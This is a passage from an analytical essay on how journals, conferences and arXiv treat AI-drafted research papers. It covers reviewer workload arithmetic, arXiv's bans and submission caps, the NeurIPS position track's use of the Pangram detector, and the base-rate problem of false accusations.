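A paper may report measurements from 400 patients. Reviewers can ask whether 400 is enough and whether the statistics are right, but they usually can't tell from the text whether the patients existed. In *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, Dougherty and Kiesler (2026) point out that the research paper developed when readers could not inspect the underlying work and had to rely on the authors' account. They think that trust based on human authorship breaks down once anyone can easily generate the account, the data and the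 code.

Eva and colleagues discuss a related objection, that journals should not publish notoriously unreliable authors. They compare a language model to a climate change sceptic whom news programmes keep interviewing. Even if he once gave an excellent interview about vaccines, viewers would have reason to distrust a programme that kept inviting him. They reply that philosophy is different because the evidence for a philosopher's claim is supposed to be in the article, where readers can assess it. This reply is plausible for philosophy, but it implies that the objection holds for experimental papers, where much of the evidence is outside the article.

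The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks origin matters even for philosophy. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes his argument that a text by a human expert is more likely to be worth attention than one from a language model, so knowing its origin helps busy people decide what to read. He adds that experts choose their words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of, and that agreeing with a sentence while reading it takes much less thought than producing it. A commenter on the same post described losing patience with difficult passages by Claude, despite having always assumed that difficult passages by people would make sense in the end.

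Dale Miller replied that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters who wrote it. Another commenter doubted this, because even good journals publish papers of very uneven quality and the author has usually thought about the subject far more than the reviewers have. Both have a point, but Schwitzgebel's evidence is most useful to someone who hasn't read the paper yet. A reviewer who has spent a day on the argument has better evidence about it than they could get from knowing who the author is or whether the author is human, but they still lack evidence about anything the paper reports rather than argues for.

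Readers need someone who knows what happened in the research and would face consequences for lying about it. Thorp makes this point in *Hating and loving AI in 2026* by describing *Science* as publishing papers "that we are willing to stake our human selves behind".

 

The people who ran an experiment can check an AI-drafted account of it against their own records. If they do, readers have the same assurance as when researchers wrote their own papers, because the data's trustworthiness never depended on a human writing the prose.

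So the objection shows that quality can't always be judged from the text alone, but not that AI drafting should count against a paper. Dougherty and Kiesler want authors to publish their data and software with the paper, along with a machine-readable record of what AI did. A journal could require the data from everyone, which would also make it harder to get away with fabricating 400 patients by hand.

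### Credit and jobs

Universities use publications to decide whom to hire and promote. Eva and colleagues imagine that Bob, who is a terrible philosopher when awake, builds a career on his sleepwritten papers and competes for a job with Maria, who has a slightly weaker research record. They admit that he might mislead the hiring committee but regard this as the committee's problem. Editors don't give an undergraduate's paper special treatment on the grounds that publication would transform her prospects, so the chance that Bob's paper might get him a job is no reason to reject it.

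That is a fair account of what editors should consider, but the committee still needs information that only Bob and the journal have. His letter about sleepwriting goes to the editors, and nobody on the committee will see it unless the journal publishes it. The philosopher Kyle van Oosterum would require authors to acknowledge this kind of help. Weinberg (2026) explains in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* that, on van Oosterum's principle, people may ask a language model to do whatever they may ask a person to do. Authors can therefore have a model find objections to their thesis, but can't have it write the article and then take the credit. Singer likewise thinks false credit is a reason to require disclosure, not to reject the article.

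A published statement of who did what would therefore deal with most of the problem, and Lu and colleagues' grades would go further. How much detail about drafting the statement needs depends on the field. A committee hiring an experimental physicist wants to know who designed the apparatus, while one hiring a philosopher may reasonably care who worked out the wording of the argument, because that can be a large part of the work in philosophy.

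Publishing AI-written papers could also leave less room in journals for papers written by people. Eva and colleagues doubt this would happen under their limits, but they consider what would follow if it did. A university might require six prestigious publications for tenure, and Maria might have five when AI-written papers fill the journals. They expect committees to adjust by relying more on teaching and service, and think philosophy might be better for it. Even if they are right, Maria would already have lost her job. Her university could prevent that by changing its requirement before considering her case, which would be kinder to everyone than asking a journal to reject good papers.

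### When checking takes longer than writing

Vladi Sassone warned in Balzer's thread that review would break down once a paper took longer to verify than to produce. He thought people who study computational complexity would recognise the situation. For many problems in that field, finding a solution takes far longer than checking one, and peer review has relied on a similar difference. A reviewer might need a day to check a paper that took its authors a year. With AI, the authors may need only an afternoon, but the review still takes a day.

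A hypothetical conference has 12,000 hours of reviewers' time a year and gives each paper three four-hour reviews. Then its submissions rise tenfold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewer hours available | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Hours available per paper | 12 | 1.2 |
| Time per review, if every paper gets three | 4 hours | 24 minutes |
| Share of papers that can get three full reviews | All | One in ten |

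If a conference has 4,000 hours of reviewing time and receives 10,000 papers, it can spend an average of 24 minutes on each, which is too little to check a proof or an experiment properly. If it spends four hours on each review instead, it can review 1,000 papers and has no time for the other 9,000. This is true whether machines or graduate students wrote the extra papers.

Munger's answer is aggressive desk rejection. He guesses that finding reviewers, collecting their reports and reaching a decision takes about 20 times as long as rejecting a paper at the desk, without counting the reviewers' own time. Suppose the same ratio applies to the conference's hours, so that screening a paper takes 36 minutes. The number of papers it can then fully review is:

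(total hours − submissions × screening time) ÷ 12

Screening 10,000 papers takes 6,000 hours, which leaves enough time to review 500. Cutting the screening time to 12 minutes per paper would leave enough for 833. But if submissions doubled again, screening at 36 minutes each would use up every hour, leaving none for review. Desk rejection therefore postpones Sassone's problem, and for how long depends on how quickly someone can recognise a bad paper.

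Screeners can't always identify a weak paper by its prose. Munger rejects papers whose writing is obviously poor, but Balzer's submissions were well written and meaningless. To catch papers like those, screeners would have to look for a claim and some support for it, which takes longer than noticing bad writing. Sassone expected conferences to need a tool that scans every submission before review, and observed that the tool would be AI too. It could find missing references or check formal proofs rather than detect AI text. That would reduce the time needed to verify a paper, which is what matters in his argument.

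Rejecting AI-written papers unread would save time, but it could also throw away many good papers. Suppose a detector flags 8,000 of the 10,000 submissions and the conference rejects them unread. Screening the other 2,000 takes 1,200 hours and leaves enough time to review 900. Suppose also that 3% of the flagged papers and 12% of the others deserve acceptance. These rates are close to the acceptance rates of 3.2% and 12% that Newport reports in *Easy is Overrated* for high-AI and low-AI papers whose editors did not know which were which. Flagged papers are much less likely to be good, but there are four times as many of them, so each group would contain 240 good papers and the conference would reject half of the good papers it received.

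Screening by quality could in principle find all 480, since there is time to review 500. Real screeners would miss some of them, perhaps many, but the conference could get better at screening. A ban would lose the same papers however skilled the screeners became.

Several other remedies ignore AI altogether:

- **A limit on submissions per person.** If 1,500 people had sent the extra 9,000 papers, six each, a limit of one would reduce the total to 2,500 and leave time to review 875. arXiv has a submission cap. But a cap does nothing if 9,000 different people send one paper each, and Contaldi found that recent growth in mathematics on arXiv came mostly from extra authors.
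- **Reviewing in return.** If the authors of each paper had to supply 12 hours of reviewing, the time per paper would not fall at all. The quality of the reviews might, since an author who can't explain their own paper is unlikely to be much use with someone else's.
- **Paid work.** Zaki, in *Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety*, wants publishers to fund better initial screening and realistic workloads, and to stop relying so heavily on unpaid reviewers.
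- **Different incentives.** The editors of *Learning, Media and Technology* expect more than 2,000 submissions this year. Belshaw (2026), in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, criticises their proposed remedies for concentrating on individual authors instead of the pressure to publish.

A cap on submissions also helps because reviewers' verdicts depend partly on luck. Dougherty and Kiesler describe a NeurIPS experiment in which different committees judged the same 166 papers and disagreed about 43. If a mediocre paper has a one in ten chance of acceptance, someone who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. AI makes it practical to write that many. A cap slows this strategy down without requiring editors to find out how the author wrote the papers.

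The example also assumes that reviewers keep volunteering. Munger is now much less willing to review for journals that send him AI-written papers they should have desk-rejected. Eva and colleagues suggest hiding a paper's origin from reviewers who might refuse, and compare such reviewers to people who irrationally refuse to review papers by left-handed authors. Munger's reluctance is more reasonable, because he has learned that these papers tend to waste his time. To win him back, journals need to stop sending him bad ones.

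### How philosophers divide

Philosophers already have to decide what to do with these papers. Maximilian Noichl estimates in *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (Daily Nous, 2026) that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. The July discussion on Daily Nous began with a professor who became convinced, after about 20 minutes, that a submission was mostly AI-written. The editor was less sure, so the professor had to write comments for an author who might not have written the paper.

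Jessie Ewesmont would have rejected the paper and said that it was AI-generated. Daniel Greco would recommend rejection for the paper's faults without mentioning AI, and was uncomfortable with rejecting a publishable paper over its authorship. Rob Hughes would reject a paper with fabricated references without further comment, give a bad paper a short review on its merits, and contact the editor about a promising one that seemed to break the journal's AI policy.

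In practice, they would have agreed about most papers. Greco had never thought a suspected AI submission was good. Kenny Easwaran, who believes that a worthwhile AI-written paper is possible, had suspected about a dozen submissions as an editor and found only one promising enough to send to a referee. He wrote fairly substantial comments on many of the others because they often contained an interesting idea that he wanted someone to develop properly. An editor who rejected them for being AI-generated would have had no reason to write those comments. These people chose to comment on a blog, so their numbers are weak evidence about the profession, but their reasons are still informative.

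Matt L and a commenter called Eric disagreed about whether referees should see authors' AI disclosures. Matt L wanted to see them because he is sometimes asked to review papers slightly outside his field, where he has to decide how far to trust an author's account of the literature. If AI had done the literature search, he would look up more of the claims. Eric thought that anyone who needed this information should decline the review. That would be a good rule if journals had referees to spare, but Matt L, who is also an editor, said that when he warns editors that a paper isn't in his main area, they almost always ask him to review it anyway.

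The deepest disagreement was about whether better papers would be worth having. A commenter called Nick argued that automating philosophy would deprive future graduate students of an activity that makes life worth living, in exchange for slightly better papers. Greco sympathised but replied that a doctor who finds working on cancer deeply meaningful would still be wrong to obstruct a cure. By the same reasoning, if philosophy papers benefit anyone besides the people who write them, philosophers should not withhold those benefits to protect their own sense of purpose.

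Daniel Groll pointed out that a cure works on patients who know nothing about it, whereas a philosophy paper does no good unless somebody can appreciate it, and people may learn to appreciate philosophy mainly by doing it. Greco largely agreed, and compared this with mathematics, which he enjoys studying although he never expected to prove anything new. Their exchange gives departments a reason to keep teaching people to write philosophy themselves, but it doesn't give referees a reason to reject the paper they are reviewing.

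### Proofs, experiments and essays

The case for judging a paper by quality alone is strongest for proofs. A proof contains everything needed to show that its theorem is true, and a proof checker can sometimes confirm it, so readers don't have to trust the author. Referees still have to decide whether the result is interesting and whether people can learn from the argument, but they can do both from the text. Poor explanation is the same fault whether a model or a person wrote the proof.

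Reviewers can assess an experiment's design and analysis from the paper, but they also need some assurance that the authors did what they report. A journal can ask for raw data, code and the name of someone who will take responsibility for each part. It should ask the same of authors who write without AI, since people invented data long before language models existed. If the authors provide these, reviewers have no reason to think less of the experiment because AI drafted the paper.

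An essay on whether knowledge requires certainty can be judged on its own, much as a proof can, although referees will disagree more about whether it succeeds. In the July discussion, J.P. Loo said that largely formal papers in philosophical logic would be no worse if an AI had written them, but he was not sure about phenomenology, the study of what experience is like for the person who has it. A paper on grief may rest on the author's report of their own grief, and readers can't check that report against anything.

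Even here, the author could have had the experience and asked a model to describe it from notes. If the author recognised the description as accurate, the paper would seem to meet the same standard as a checked account of an experiment. But Schwitzgebel's worry about nodding along is most serious in this case. A physicist can compare an AI's sentence with a logbook, while someone describing grief has only a memory and may find it hard to tell a fluent, nearly right sentence from the one they would have written.

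## How do journals, conferences and preprint servers treat these papers?

Only the authors can know whether an AI's sentences express what they meant, so venues base their rules on what an editor or moderator can observe. Some rules apply when a paper shows signs that nobody checked it, and others when it shows signs that a machine wrote it. A third kind limits the number or type of papers people can submit, regardless of those signs. The same careful author's paper can be allowed under one kind of rule and rejected under another.

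### Penalties for unchecked text

In May 2026, arXiv announced that it would ban authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked what a language model wrote. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, posted examples of such evidence on X. They included hallucinated references and comments from the model to its user left in the paper, such as an offer to revise a 200-word summary or an instruction to replace the made-up numbers in a table with real ones. After the ban, arXiv will take these authors' papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them.

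Dietterich's reason was that when authors have clearly not checked a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". His reasoning is convincing for the table, because the authors have presented invented numbers as data. The leftover offer to revise a summary shows at least that nobody read that sentence. A single false reference is weaker evidence, because a careful author like Maxim Topaz can miss one, and others can copy one without using a model. A ban for 18 such references would fit the word "incontrovertible", but a ban for one would be hard to reconcile with it.

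Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described slightly more lenient penalties to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. Depending on why arXiv suspended them, they may then have to submit peer-reviewed work, but typically only for their next three papers. He said the policy enforces standards arXiv already had. arXiv uses a detection algorithm to look for suspect papers, and readers can complain about those already posted.

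arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible, as long as they agreed to have their names on the paper. This is stricter than Michael Shulman's collective standard. Nine authors who did their own parts carefully could be in trouble because the tenth pasted in a paragraph unread. arXiv makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members. It would leave the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted the paper, and might suspend that person as well. Sigurðsson said this was not hypothetical. Members of collaborations have posted papers without internal clearance, and complete outsiders have listed a collaboration as an author without telling it.

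Research integrity experts told Times Higher Education that they liked the aim of the ban, but they disagreed about whether it would work. Anna Abalkina, of the Free University of Berlin, welcomed it as a measure against paper mills, businesses that produce papers and sell authorship on them, and pointed out that legitimate authors could still appeal. Reese Richardson, of Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could apply the ban consistently. Thousands of papers with hallucinated references may reach arXiv each year, and staff would have to judge each case and then hear the appeals. At two hours each, 3,000 cases would occupy three or four people full time. Richardson thought authors would have little reason to start checking their references if arXiv punished only a few of them.

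The ACM also penalises careless use of AI, but its penalties depend on who was careless and how often. Jonathan Aldrich explained in Balzer's thread how the ACM's five levels might apply:

- A student who used AI harmlessly and did not know about the disclosure rule might get a warning (Level I) and have to add a correction if the paper was already out.
- If AI had compromised the integrity of the paper, the ACM would reject or retract it (Level II).
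- A senior researcher who should have known better might get a one-year ban for carelessness (Level III).
- Intentional or repeated violations could bring two years (Level IV), and only violations that were severe, intentional and repeated would bring five (Level V).

Since Aldrich wrote this, the ACM has stopped asking authors to disclose AI help with writing, so his student would now need a warning only for failing to report AI use in the research itself. Aldrich added that five-year bans are normally for people who form reviewing rings, commit severe misconduct or harass others. Conference chairs can handle many Level II cases during review, as long as they notify the ACM's ethics committee. More serious cases may involve lawyers and long investigations.

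A first-year student who leaves a chatbot's comment in a paper would therefore probably lose that paper at an ACM conference, but could lose access to arXiv for a year. The ACM's approach is fairer to the student, but arXiv's takes less work, because moderators can see the comment and don't have to find out what the student knew or intended. A year's ban from arXiv matters more than it used to because, as Richardson pointed out, in fields like computer science a paper on arXiv can itself bring some of the status that authors used to get from a journal or conference.

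### A conference that required human writing

The position paper track at NeurIPS 2026 allowed authors to use AI in their research but required people to write the paper, limiting AI to "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. An author who had thoroughly checked an AI draft and disclosed it would still have broken the rule.

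The track's chairs gave several reasons on the NeurIPS blog. They thought that letting AI write argumentative papers did little for the research community. AI text is often polished but can drift from what its authors meant, and reviewers then have to work out whether the authors stand behind each claim. Even when the text is coherent, it may be unclear who deserves credit for the ideas. The chairs accepted that a responsible author could verify every line and use AI only to rephrase their own ideas. But readers can't tell from the paper whether the author did this, and there were too many suspect submissions to rely on authors' word.

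They used Pangram to enforce the rule, in several steps.

1. **A first scan.** Pangram divided each paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimated the probability that each contained AI-generated text. It flagged a window if the probability was above 0.75. A paper's score was the percentage of its windows that Pangram flagged, and 273 of the 969 submissions scored 100%.
2. **Smaller windows.** Pangram might flag a long window in which AI had written only a few sentences. The chairs therefore tried windows of about 100 and 50 words on ten papers that ChatGPT had generated. With 100-word windows, all ten scored at least 70% and seven scored at least 90%. With 50-word windows, only three reached 70% and none reached 90%.
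3. **A stricter scan.** The chairs chose 100-word windows, accepting that they would miss more AI text. The share of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.
4. **A test of permitted uses.** They took a 100-word passage from each of ten papers published at FAccT in 2022, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-5.5 alter them in 12 ways, from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged none of the permissible uses, even when the wording had changed substantially, but did flag the clearly forbidden ones. When AI completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if AI had written 20% or less.

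A 6,000-word paper would have about 60 windows in the stricter scan, so Pangram would have to flag 54 of them for a score of 90%. The chairs combined the score with what they knew about the authors:

| Score | Other condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Desk rejection | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several papers alone, at least one scoring this high, or had another paper desk-rejected | Desk rejection | 79 |
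| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or made no declaration | Desk rejection | 22 |
| 80% to just under 90% | None | Desk rejection unless the authors supplied evidence by 15 June | 123 |

Authors normally could not appeal the rejection of the first 178 papers. The treatment in the second row is the hardest to defend. Suppose two papers scored 85%, and one had an author whose other submission had already been desk-rejected. That paper would be rejected immediately, while the other paper's authors could defend theirs. A pattern of suspect papers makes it more likely that someone broke the rule, but it is also a good reason to ask for evidence, and these authors had no chance to give any. If the paper had several authors, the rest might not have known about the other submission.

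In the third row, the chairs punished concealment more than AI writing. They rejected a paper that scored 60% if its authors had denied using AI, but listed no action against a paper with the same score if its authors had declared it. About 600 papers scored at least 50% in the stricter scan, so roughly 300 escaped both outcomes. Disclosure protected authors in this range, although disclosure rules often put candid authors at a disadvantage.

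For each of the 123 borderline papers, the authors had to provide an online version history with three points marked. The first had to establish that they had developed the paper's substance without AI, the second was the paper after the most substantial AI edits, and the third was the paper as submitted. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The chairs announced this before hearing any appeals, so the final number of rejections could have been anywhere from 178 to 301, or 18% to 31% of submissions.

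The appeal tested something slightly different from the rule. An author who wrote a rough but complete paper and then had AI rewrite every sentence could supply the history the chairs wanted, even though few of the final sentences were the author's. Someone who worked out the same argument in conversation with the AI could not, because they had no separate version from before the AI was involved. The chairs expect such records to become normal, and authors could provide them much more easily if they knew from the start that they had to keep them.

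Some people who objected to the rejections thought the chairs were solving the wrong problem. A commenter called Robin, on the statistics blog where Jessica Hullman discussed the case, didn't mind who wrote a paper if it was well written and convincing and made a meaningful contribution. Robin thought the real problem was that NeurIPS and similar venues receive far too many submissions, as they did before AI. Another commenter suspected that the company behind the detector might not want its error rate to reach zero, because authors who fear a false accusation have a reason to pay the company to check their papers first. Neither objection shows that the chairs treated these authors unfairly. The authors had agreed to a clear rule before submitting, and could have sent their work to another track of the conference with a different rule on AI.

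### Judging origin without a detector

SocArXiv, the social science archive, also wants less machine-written work but refuses to use software to identify it. In November 2025 it stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months to relieve its moderators and write a policy, which it released in March 2026. Its director, Philip Cohen, said the archive wanted to keep out fraudulent research, reduce the amount of text written by language models and encourage authors to be honest about their tools. It would insist on human judgement and not "defer to automated systems". Authors could submit work produced by a language model to aiXiv, an archive that accepts it.

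Cohen admitted that this approach would not be perfectly consistent, and promised only that the archive would try to be fair and do its best with appeals. A moderator can consider things Pangram can't measure, such as whether an independent researcher with an odd style has a real question. But moderators also have hunches about who sounds like a machine, and an author can't test a hunch on papers from 2022. Moderators who suspect AI would do better to cite a fault in the paper when they decline it, as Kevin Munger recommends to journal editors.

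Reviewers can refuse AI-written papers even where the venue allows them. The *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, hosted on Hullman's website, is a public statement by reviewers who decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. Reviewers normally assume that authors deliberately chose each claim and can defend it, and the signatories think AI prose gives them less reason to assume this. They don't want venues to accept or reject papers on evidence of AI writing alone, and they don't condone breaking confidentiality by uploading manuscripts to detection services. They hope to push venues to find better ways to establish that authors are accountable before sending papers out for review.

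Volunteer reviewers can reasonably decline to review AI-drafted papers, since nobody has a right to a particular volunteer's attention. But if many reviewers did this, editors would struggle to find anyone to review an AI-drafted paper, however good it was. Its authors would wait months without learning why, which would be worse for them than an honest desk rejection.

### How often are detectors wrong?

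The fairest way to measure false alarms is to run a detector on papers from before ChatGPT, because people almost certainly wrote them. Yanai Elazar and Maria Antoniak did this in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* with computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. The detector Pangram flagged none of them. An older method, which estimates the share of AI text in a whole collection from its adjectives, attributed 13.1% of the review papers to AI. The NeurIPS chairs ran Pangram on 159 FAccT papers from 2022, and it flagged fewer than half the windows in every paper. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, found that Pangram classed almost none of the economics papers from 2022 as AI.

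These results are good, but the samples are small. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of papers, it would still have a one in five chance of flagging none of the 159, and even a true rate of nearly 2% can't quite be ruled out. Hullman (2026) reports in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* that Pangram's own audits found a rate of about one in 10,000. An external audit found almost no false alarms on passages of medium length or longer.

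The results also depend on what counts as a flagged paper. Goldsmith-Pinkham found that almost half of the economics papers on arXiv now have at least one 300-word passage that Pangram classifies as AI-written. A journal that rejected papers for one such passage would reject almost half of them, though many may contain only a paragraph of AI text.

The figures above do not separate people who write English as a second language from other authors, so the evidence about them is mostly indirect. Researchers all over the world post English papers on arXiv, so the papers from before ChatGPT must include many by second-language writers, and Pangram did not single them out. The risk of being flagged is greater now that these writers can use AI to improve their English. In the NeurIPS chairs' test, Pangram did not flag permissible changes to a text, and the chairs counted translation and heavy copy-editing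 as borderline permissible. However, the test covered only ten passages, and David Crotty reports that even the best detectors may give polished or translated text the same label as text AI wrote.

Such a label might not be an error. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), which examines detectors on academic abstracts, distinguishes two ways to classify text that a person wrote and a model lightly edited. A detector that flags this text is right if it counts as AI text, but raises a false alarm if it counts as a person's work with some help. A chemist whose journal allows language editing but bans AI drafting would certainly see the flag as a false alarm.

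Even a low rate of false alarms can produce many false accusations if few authors have used AI. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written papers and 1% of papers written by people. The share of flagged papers that people wrote is

(1 − *p*) × 0.01 ÷ [(1 − *p*) × 0.01 + *p* × 0.9]

where *p* is the share of all submissions that AI wrote. For a track with 969 submissions, this gives:

| | A quarter AI-written | 2% AI-written |
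|---|---|---|
| AI-written papers | 242 | 19 |
| AI-written papers flagged | 218 | 17 |
| Human-written papers flagged | 7 | 9 or 10 |
| Share of flagged papers that people wrote | About 3% | About 35% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but the second has few AI-written papers, so false alarms make up a much larger share of the flags there. An editor can therefore trust a flag more at a venue where many papers are AI-written. The NeurIPS position paper track was clearly such a venue, since Pangram's default scan flagged at least half the windows in 70.5% of its papers. At FAccT in 2025, it did so in only two of 204 papers (1%), about as many as a 1% false-alarm rate would produce if nobody had used AI.

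If the false-positive rate is actually closer to one in 1,000, only about 5% of flagged papers would be human-written even when 2% of submissions are AI-written. Some people would still be falsely accused. Hearing appeals is much less work for a conference with a few dozen flagged papers than for one with hundreds, so the venues where an accusation is most likely to be false can also hear appeals most easily.

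### What an accurate flag leaves out

Hullman asks what a conference should do if the detector makes almost no mistakes. In her model there are three kinds of authors:

- **Type A** authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing.
- **Type B** authors let AI do much of the thinking and much of the writing.
- **Type C** authors have their own ideas but direct an AI to write everything.

The conference wants to keep out type B. The detector flags types B and C equally often and almost never flags type A, so the chance that a flagged paper comes from a type B author is approximately

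*B* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

where *B* and *C* are the shares of all authors who belong to each type. If 40% are type B and 20% are type C, the chance is two in three. A third of the authors whose papers the conference rejected would have had their own ideas, even though the detector had made no mistake about who wrote the text.

Whether the conference should reject the flagged papers also depends on which error is worse. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting through an unacceptable one, the conference should reject only when the chance of type B is above two in three, which is exactly the chance in this example. If five percentage points moved from type A to type C, the chance would fall to 62%, too low to justify rejection. If rejecting an acceptable paper is three times as bad, the chance would have to be above 75%.

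Hullman invented these proportions and advises readers to be sceptical of them. But the model shows that a conference would need to know how many of the people who have AI write their papers did the thinking themselves, and a better detector can't measure that. The authors in cases 1 and 2 are type C or close to it.

Authors will also adapt to the filter. Hullman points out that when people's success depends on a measurable sign of what others want, they put effort into the sign. Authors may remove dashes and stock phrases without improving the research. Suppose enough of them disguise AI text that the detector in the earlier example catches 50% of it instead of 90%. The human-written share of flagged papers would rise from about 3% to 6% if a quarter of submissions were AI-written, and from 35% to about half if 2% were. The authors who escaped detection would mostly be those who had disguised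 their text, while an author who openly submitted a carefully checked AI draft would be caught every time.

Hullman nevertheless doubts that discouraging AI writing currently harms science as much as having to read large numbers of questionable AI-generated papers. That may be right for a conference this year. But authors can learn to evade a detector before the next deadline, so its results from the first year, when nobody expected it, will probably be its best.

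### Limits on how much and what kind

arXiv has also adopted rules that apply regardless of who or what wrote a paper. On 31 October 2025, it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Authors have to supply proof. The Decoder reports arXiv's reasons. Reviews used to be rare and good, but many of the new ones were little more than an "annotated bibliography", and they are among the easiest papers to mass-produce with AI.

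Elazar and Antoniak tested this reasoning in January 2026. AI text was indeed more common in reviews than in other computer science papers, but reviews are far less numerous. They estimate that in 2025 arXiv posted 4,783 reviews and 26,801 other papers with AI-generated abstracts, so reviews made up only about 15% of the total. These estimates used only titles and abstracts, as arXiv's first automatic screening does. When they ran the full text of a sample of the flagged papers through Pangram, it flagged 51% of the reviews and 59% of the other papers. Applying those rates to the 2025 figures would make the reviews' share slightly smaller.

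The rule also affects some subjects much more than others. Reviews and position papers make up 49% of papers in the section on computers and society, but only 2% of those in computer vision. A scholar who studies the effects of AI on schools may write little besides reviews and position papers. But Elazar and Antoniak could see only the papers arXiv had posted, not those its moderators had rejected. If moderators had been rejecting huge numbers of bad reviews, the rule could have saved them a lot of work that these figures don't measure. arXiv did not publish data that would show whether this was the case.

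Since January 2026, new authors on arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough, Gault (2026) reports for 404 Media. On 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a calendar month, with no more than three active at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced the limits, calls them a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Moderators could already restrain unusually prolific submitters, but only because there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write.

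arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. It therefore took eight years to double the first time and two years to double again. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Dietterich blamed a fairly small proportion of authors who send many low-quality papers, which can delay everyone else's by days or weeks. arXiv had seen more narrow papers with little in them, more studies that authors had sliced into several articles, and more dense AI-written papers.

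Submissions to arXiv kept rising despite the cap. They reached a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the cap, so we can't conclude from one month that it failed. But the cap can do little about growth that comes from extra authors, which is most of the growth in mathematics.

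The limit is also easy to avoid because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) observed that members of a large collaboration can therefore take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) adds that arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate, and a paper mill with enough names to submit under can do the same.

Prachee Avasthi, who has long promoted preprints, makes the fullest case against arXiv's cap on submissions. She argues that it mostly hurts honest researchers, such as a laboratory with three papers to post after two years' work or a student who wants to post thesis chapters. Papers withdrawn before arXiv announces them don't count towards the limit, but rejected papers do, so a cautious author may hold back something unusual. The cap applies to every category, although submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while other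 categories doubled. Avasthi's deeper objection is that the cap ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have. A researcher with automated equipment and AI agents may get from a question to a result in days, while still choosing the question and judging the answer.

The first of these drawbacks seems modest. The laboratory can post two papers now and the third at the start of next month, or ask a co-author to submit it. Someone who finishes a good paper every week would be much worse off, because their backlog would grow by about two papers a month, though few people outside mathematics or machine learning can work that fast yet. The objection that the limit is poorly targeted is stronger. If arXiv knows that a small group of authors causes most of the trouble, it could limit people after several rejections and leave everyone else alone.

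Avasthi would replace the cap with better automated screening. Authors would link their claims to raw data, code and records of what AI did, and papers with these records would move quickly while the others waited. Software would recalculate the statistics and check whether the methods supported the claims. This would suit experimental work, which leaves plenty of records, better than an essay or a pencil-and-paper proof. Sigurðsson warned CERN Courier that screening tools take a lot of work to test and install, and soon stop working as AI changes and authors adapt to them.

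An origin rule would exclude work like the post that contains this criticism. Avasthi discloses at the top that she ranted to Claude, had it organise her complaints into a draft, then argued with it and revised wherever she disagreed. The objections to the cap are hers, and she could presumably defend every one.

### The rules applied to the four test cases

In cases 1 and 2, the authors checked and understood their paper, but only those in case 1 disclosed the AI drafting. In case 3, the paper is sound but its authors don't understand it. In case 4, the paper is faulty and nobody checked it.

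| Rule | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv's one-year ban | No ban | No ban, though arXiv requires disclosure | No ban, because the text shows no sign of neglect | Ban, if the signs are clear enough |
| ACM penalties | None | None for the writing since May 2026 | None for the lack of understanding | Rejection or retraction, and possibly a ban |
| NeurIPS position paper track | Rejection at a score of 90%, and usually at 80% without good evidence | Rejection at a score of 50% | As in case 1 or 2, depending on disclosure | As in case 1 or 2, depending on disclosure |
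| SocArXiv | Moderators decide | Moderators decide | Moderators decide | Moderators decide |
| arXiv's cap | Third paper waits | Third paper waits | Third paper waits | Third paper waits |
| arXiv's rule on computer science reviews | Needs prior acceptance | Needs prior acceptance | Needs prior acceptance | Needs prior acceptance |

Rules against unchecked text separate case 4 from case 1, which is what most people in this debate want. The NeurIPS rule does not, because it relies on a detector and both cases contain the same kind of prose. It can even favour case 4, because if the careless authors rewrote enough sentences to lower their score and the careful authors left a good draft alone, only the careful authors would have their paper rejected.

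Case 3 gets past almost every rule. A sound paper with real references contains nothing a moderator could call incontrovertible evidence, and NeurIPS would reject it for its prose without learning that its authors couldn't explain it. Of the practices described so far, only interviews like TMLR's and the proposed supervised exam would reveal this. Jon Sterling considered submitting such work a severe breach of ethics, but venues currently reserve their harshest penalties for a different offence.

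Venues differ most in how they treat case 2. The ACM no longer objects to undisclosed AI use, while the NeurIPS track desk-rejected 22 papers largely because of it. Journals often have a strict disclosure rule that they do not enforce. When Munger reported missing or incomplete disclosures, the editors who would not act told him he could mention his concerns in his review.
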